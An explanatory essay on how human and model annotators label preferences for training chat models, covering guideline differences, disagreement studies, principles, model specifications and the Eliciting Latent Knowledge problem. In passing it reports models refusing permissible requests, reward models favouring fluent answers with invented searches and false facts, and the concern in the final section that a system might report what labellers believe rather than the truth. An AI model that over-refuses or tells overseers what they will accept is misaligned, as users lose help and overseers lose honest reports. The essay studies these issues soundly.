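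### Two sets of instructions from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, how often they ranked answers as its researchers did. It asked them to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness came first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first when they evaluated the finished models, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about. Using that order in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. The training and evaluation labels therefore defined different tasks.

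The evaluation instructions included an exception to their ranking. Contractors could prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. They had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that they ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

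OpenAI stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because they had to guess how somebody might use it. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. All 19 who answered a survey said the instructions made their task clear, so people can find guidelines clear and still disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons.

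Anthropic gave its crowd workers more freedom. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that varied data would make up for less checking. Workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. They knew what they wanted because they wrote the requests themselves, whereas OpenAI's contractors often had to infer what a stranger wanted.

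Anthropic selected workers mainly by how well they wrote, not by their labels. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.26, since guessing would give 50% agreement. The researchers suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons used to calculate this figure were a poor sample.

The workers did have some rules, on a linked page of expanded instructions that told them never to reward made-up facts or a model's claim to have looked something up. The page called quoting an exact air fare of $317 "a terrible response", because the model couldn't have had access to the price.

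One pair of answers written by Anthropic's researchers shows how the instructions differ. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other claims to have searched Google and explains the Electoral College fluently, but says there are 270 electors and 250 are needed to win. The correct figures are 538 and 270.

| Instructions | Label they favour | Reason |
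|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training data | the explanation | Helpfulness comes first, and the other answer offers almost none. |
| OpenAI, final evaluation | either | The explanation is much more helpful, but it may be more than "slightly" less truthful. |
| Anthropic, short question | either | The worker decides how to weigh helpfulness against honesty. |
| Anthropic, expanded instructions | "I don't know" | The explanation contains false facts and an invented search. |

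Even the first row isn't certain, because a contractor who noticed the wrong numbers might not consider the explanation helpful. For a contractor who missed them, the claim about Google would be the only reason to reject the explanation under either company's rules.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two datasets in which several people compared the same answers. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. After setting aside pairs where annotators had only slight preferences, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators favoured different answers on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

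They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes. The table lists the most common causes, and a pair can have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
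| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

These causes need different remedies. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the database program and the other began to act like one. The user's request was ambiguous, though guidelines could still tell annotators how to treat such requests. A rule to prefer short answers would settle many disputes about length, but some users would still want the longer answer. Whether such a rule is an improvement depends on whether the developer wants prescriptive or descriptive labels.

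The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers independently categorised the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6, so the percentages are approximate.

Much of this disagreement did not show in ordinary reward models' predictions. Zhang and colleagues combined each answer's helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5, into one score and trained a reward model to predict it. The model's predictions for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when people had strong preferences in both directions. Training a chat model on such scores rewards it nearly as much for adopting one side's taste as for correcting an answer that everybody disliked.

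The researchers also trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on, but the developer must still decide how the chat model should handle them.

### How much a set of principles decides

Some developers write principles for human or language-model annotators. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often such principles determine the better answer. They used 21 principles that an earlier project had gathered from the public, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair, if either, fitted each principle better.

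Comparing two answers against a set of principles has three possible results. The principles agree if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict if two favour different answers, as when "Take an aspirin" is more directly helpful but "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert. If none favours either answer, the principles give the annotator no basis for choosing.

The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs in two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset. When the principles agreed, Anthropic's workers had chosen the other answer 28.9% of the time. The figure for PKU-SafeRLHF was 14.4%.

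Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. Anthropic's workers never saw the 21 principles and may have noticed something that none of the principles covers, or GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle. The researchers acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer is cruel takes judgement. Having people apply the principles to a sample would show how many of the 28.9% really depart from them.

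When principles conflict, preference labels show which ones annotators put first, an order that nobody wrote down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) uses helpfulness as an example. If annotators repeatedly favour it over a competing principle, it has priority in practice, whatever the official list implies. In Anthropic's data, avoiding racism and sexism usually won such conflicts and being helpful usually lost, as one would expect in data about harm, but no principle won every time.

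Reward models learned these priorities fairly well. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models ranked every pair of principles. On Anthropic's data, a reward model based on Llama ordered 14% of the pairs differently from people. The chat model trained on its scores ordered 71% differently, compared with 69% before that training. This suggests that the priorities were lost in the last step, but the researchers had the chat model choose between two answers and didn't examine what it wrote. When the principles all favoured one answer, it also chose the other about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so its choices may be a poor guide to how it answers users.

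Another approach is to label each quality separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowd workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently. For the question "How to become a serial killer", the more complete answer is rated more helpful but less harmless. Separate labels record this conflict and let the developer decide how to settle it, whereas a single label would record only which quality mattered more to one worker.

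### Extracting principles from the choices

A program may be able to write down annotators' unwritten priorities. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a model applies them.

A language model first proposes rules that would explain the choice in each labelled pair, such as "select the more polite output". A program then groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and tests it on the labelled pairs. It discards rules that are wrong more often than right or apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. A model then uses the best remaining rules to label pairs not used in the search.

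On ordinary preference labels, GPT-4o did about as well without the extracted principles as with them. This makes the principles hard to evaluate, because the model may have picked the better answer without using them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the worse answer was preferred. With principles extracted from 324 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 61% of the remaining labels, compared with 34% when a model simply chose the better answer. The principles must have contained information about the labels, though they left 39% of the choices unexplained. With principles from a smaller set, the older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. Findeis and colleagues also note that other lists of principles could summarise the same choices.

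Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start with the answers instead of the labels. Their program converts both answers in each pair into numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one set from the other. It then learns 32 features that describe these differences, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and a statistical model estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

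| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's | expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
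| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a website where the public compares chatbots. Its users vote against refusals, while Anthropic's workers preferred them when a request was dangerous. Developers often combine preference datasets, so a model may be trained both for and against the same behaviour. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, the resulting model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in general performance.

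The features correlate with annotators' choices but don't prove why anyone chose an answer. Still, 60% of annotators' own written explanations matched at least one feature of the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those that didn't apply. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.67 and a trained reward model 0.77. The features therefore don't describe everything the reward model had learned.

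The method also shows which preferences a dataset can't measure. If both answers in every pair refuse, the labels contain no information about refusals, just as assertions alone can't separate Rule A from Rule B in the example of Jo's cat. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction about starting conversations on values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values, so they differ more in content. Labels from annotators with identical instructions can therefore contain information about different preferences.

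### Whether longer rules close the gaps

Companies now write long documents, called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and language models do much of the labelling used to enforce them. A longer specification should leave fewer cases to the labeller's judgement, as Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines on hate speech did.

Those guidelines defined one concept, however, and a specification has to balance many. Buyl and colleagues note that a new principle can decide between responses where the existing principles could not, but will probably also create conflicts. Making principles narrower reduces conflict but leaves more comparisons undecided. Three principles form three pairs that could conflict, and 21 form 210. A specification would need either a ranking of the principles or a rule for each pair. A ranking can introduce new vague terms, as OpenAI's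 2022 exception for "slightly" less truthful answers did.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for such cases. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then used language models to write requests that put the two values in conflict. One request was for a punchy paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

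Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

To test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read OpenAI's entire published specification and vote on whether each answer from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five models' answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the five disagreed strongly.

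When models answer in different ways and every answer fails, the rules may conflict. For example, some requests for risky information had possible research uses, so refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions, and helping broke the safety rules. But five models can also fail because none of them learned a perfectly consistent rule, so the 5.1% doesn't measure contradictions directly. The researchers also designed the requests to cause conflict, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations.

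The judges' disagreements are better evidence of gaps, because all three judged the same answers against the same specification. Any two of them agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. The specification left unclear whether an omission can violate that rule, which one added sentence could settle.

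Sometimes the specification allowed very different answers. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges accepted all the answers, so an annotator choosing between two of them would need a reason that isn't in the specification.

Looking for disagreement between models can also miss a gap in the specification if the models share a habit, for the same reason that a high kappa can miss one. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification contained rules about factual accuracy and also told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The conflict between these rules became apparent only when the judges compared the models' answers with the specification.

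### What is true and what the labeller would believe

Better rules can't fix every ambiguity in human labels. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and understands what happens in the vault better than its owners do. The owners, who see only a camera image, train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using their own answers as labels.

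| What happened | Camera image | What is true | What the owners would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody entered. | the diamond | It's there. | It's there. |
| A thief took the diamond. | an empty stand | It's gone. | It's gone. |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera. | the diamond | It's gone. | It's there. |

The first two cases fit both "report what is true" and "report what the labeller would believe", and only the third separates them. With Rules A and B, someone could add a question to the data and label it according to the intended rule. Here the owners would label the third case wrongly, so adding it would teach the system to report their mistake. Telling the owners to label truthfully wouldn't help, because they already think they are doing so.

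Anthropic's election pair is a simpler version of the problem. The company told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anthropic's preference model, another name for a reward model, strongly favoured the fluent explanation with the wrong numbers. A labeller could have looked up the number of electors, whereas Christiano and colleagues were concerned with cases that labellers have no way to check.

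The main reply is that labels aren't the only influence on what a model learns. If a system already represents the diamond's location, reporting it may be easier than working out what a person would conclude from the camera image. If training favours simpler solutions, it could then produce the truthful rule even though the labels fit both rules. Christiano and colleagues answered that a very capable system might represent the world so differently from people that translating its representation into human terms would be harder than predicting people's answers. They wanted a method that would work even then, so they could accept that the truthful rule is often easier to learn and still consider the problem unsolved.

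Existing results don't distinguish between the two rules. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but either rule could explain this wherever the labellers knew the truth. Researchers can learn more from questions that they can answer correctly but that would fool the labellers. The election pair is close to such a test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that in all three of the preference model's most confident errors on its evaluation set, the model chose a polished but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. But people wrote the misleading answer in the election pair, and the preference model had trained only on model-written answers, so unfamiliar text may also have contributed to that error.
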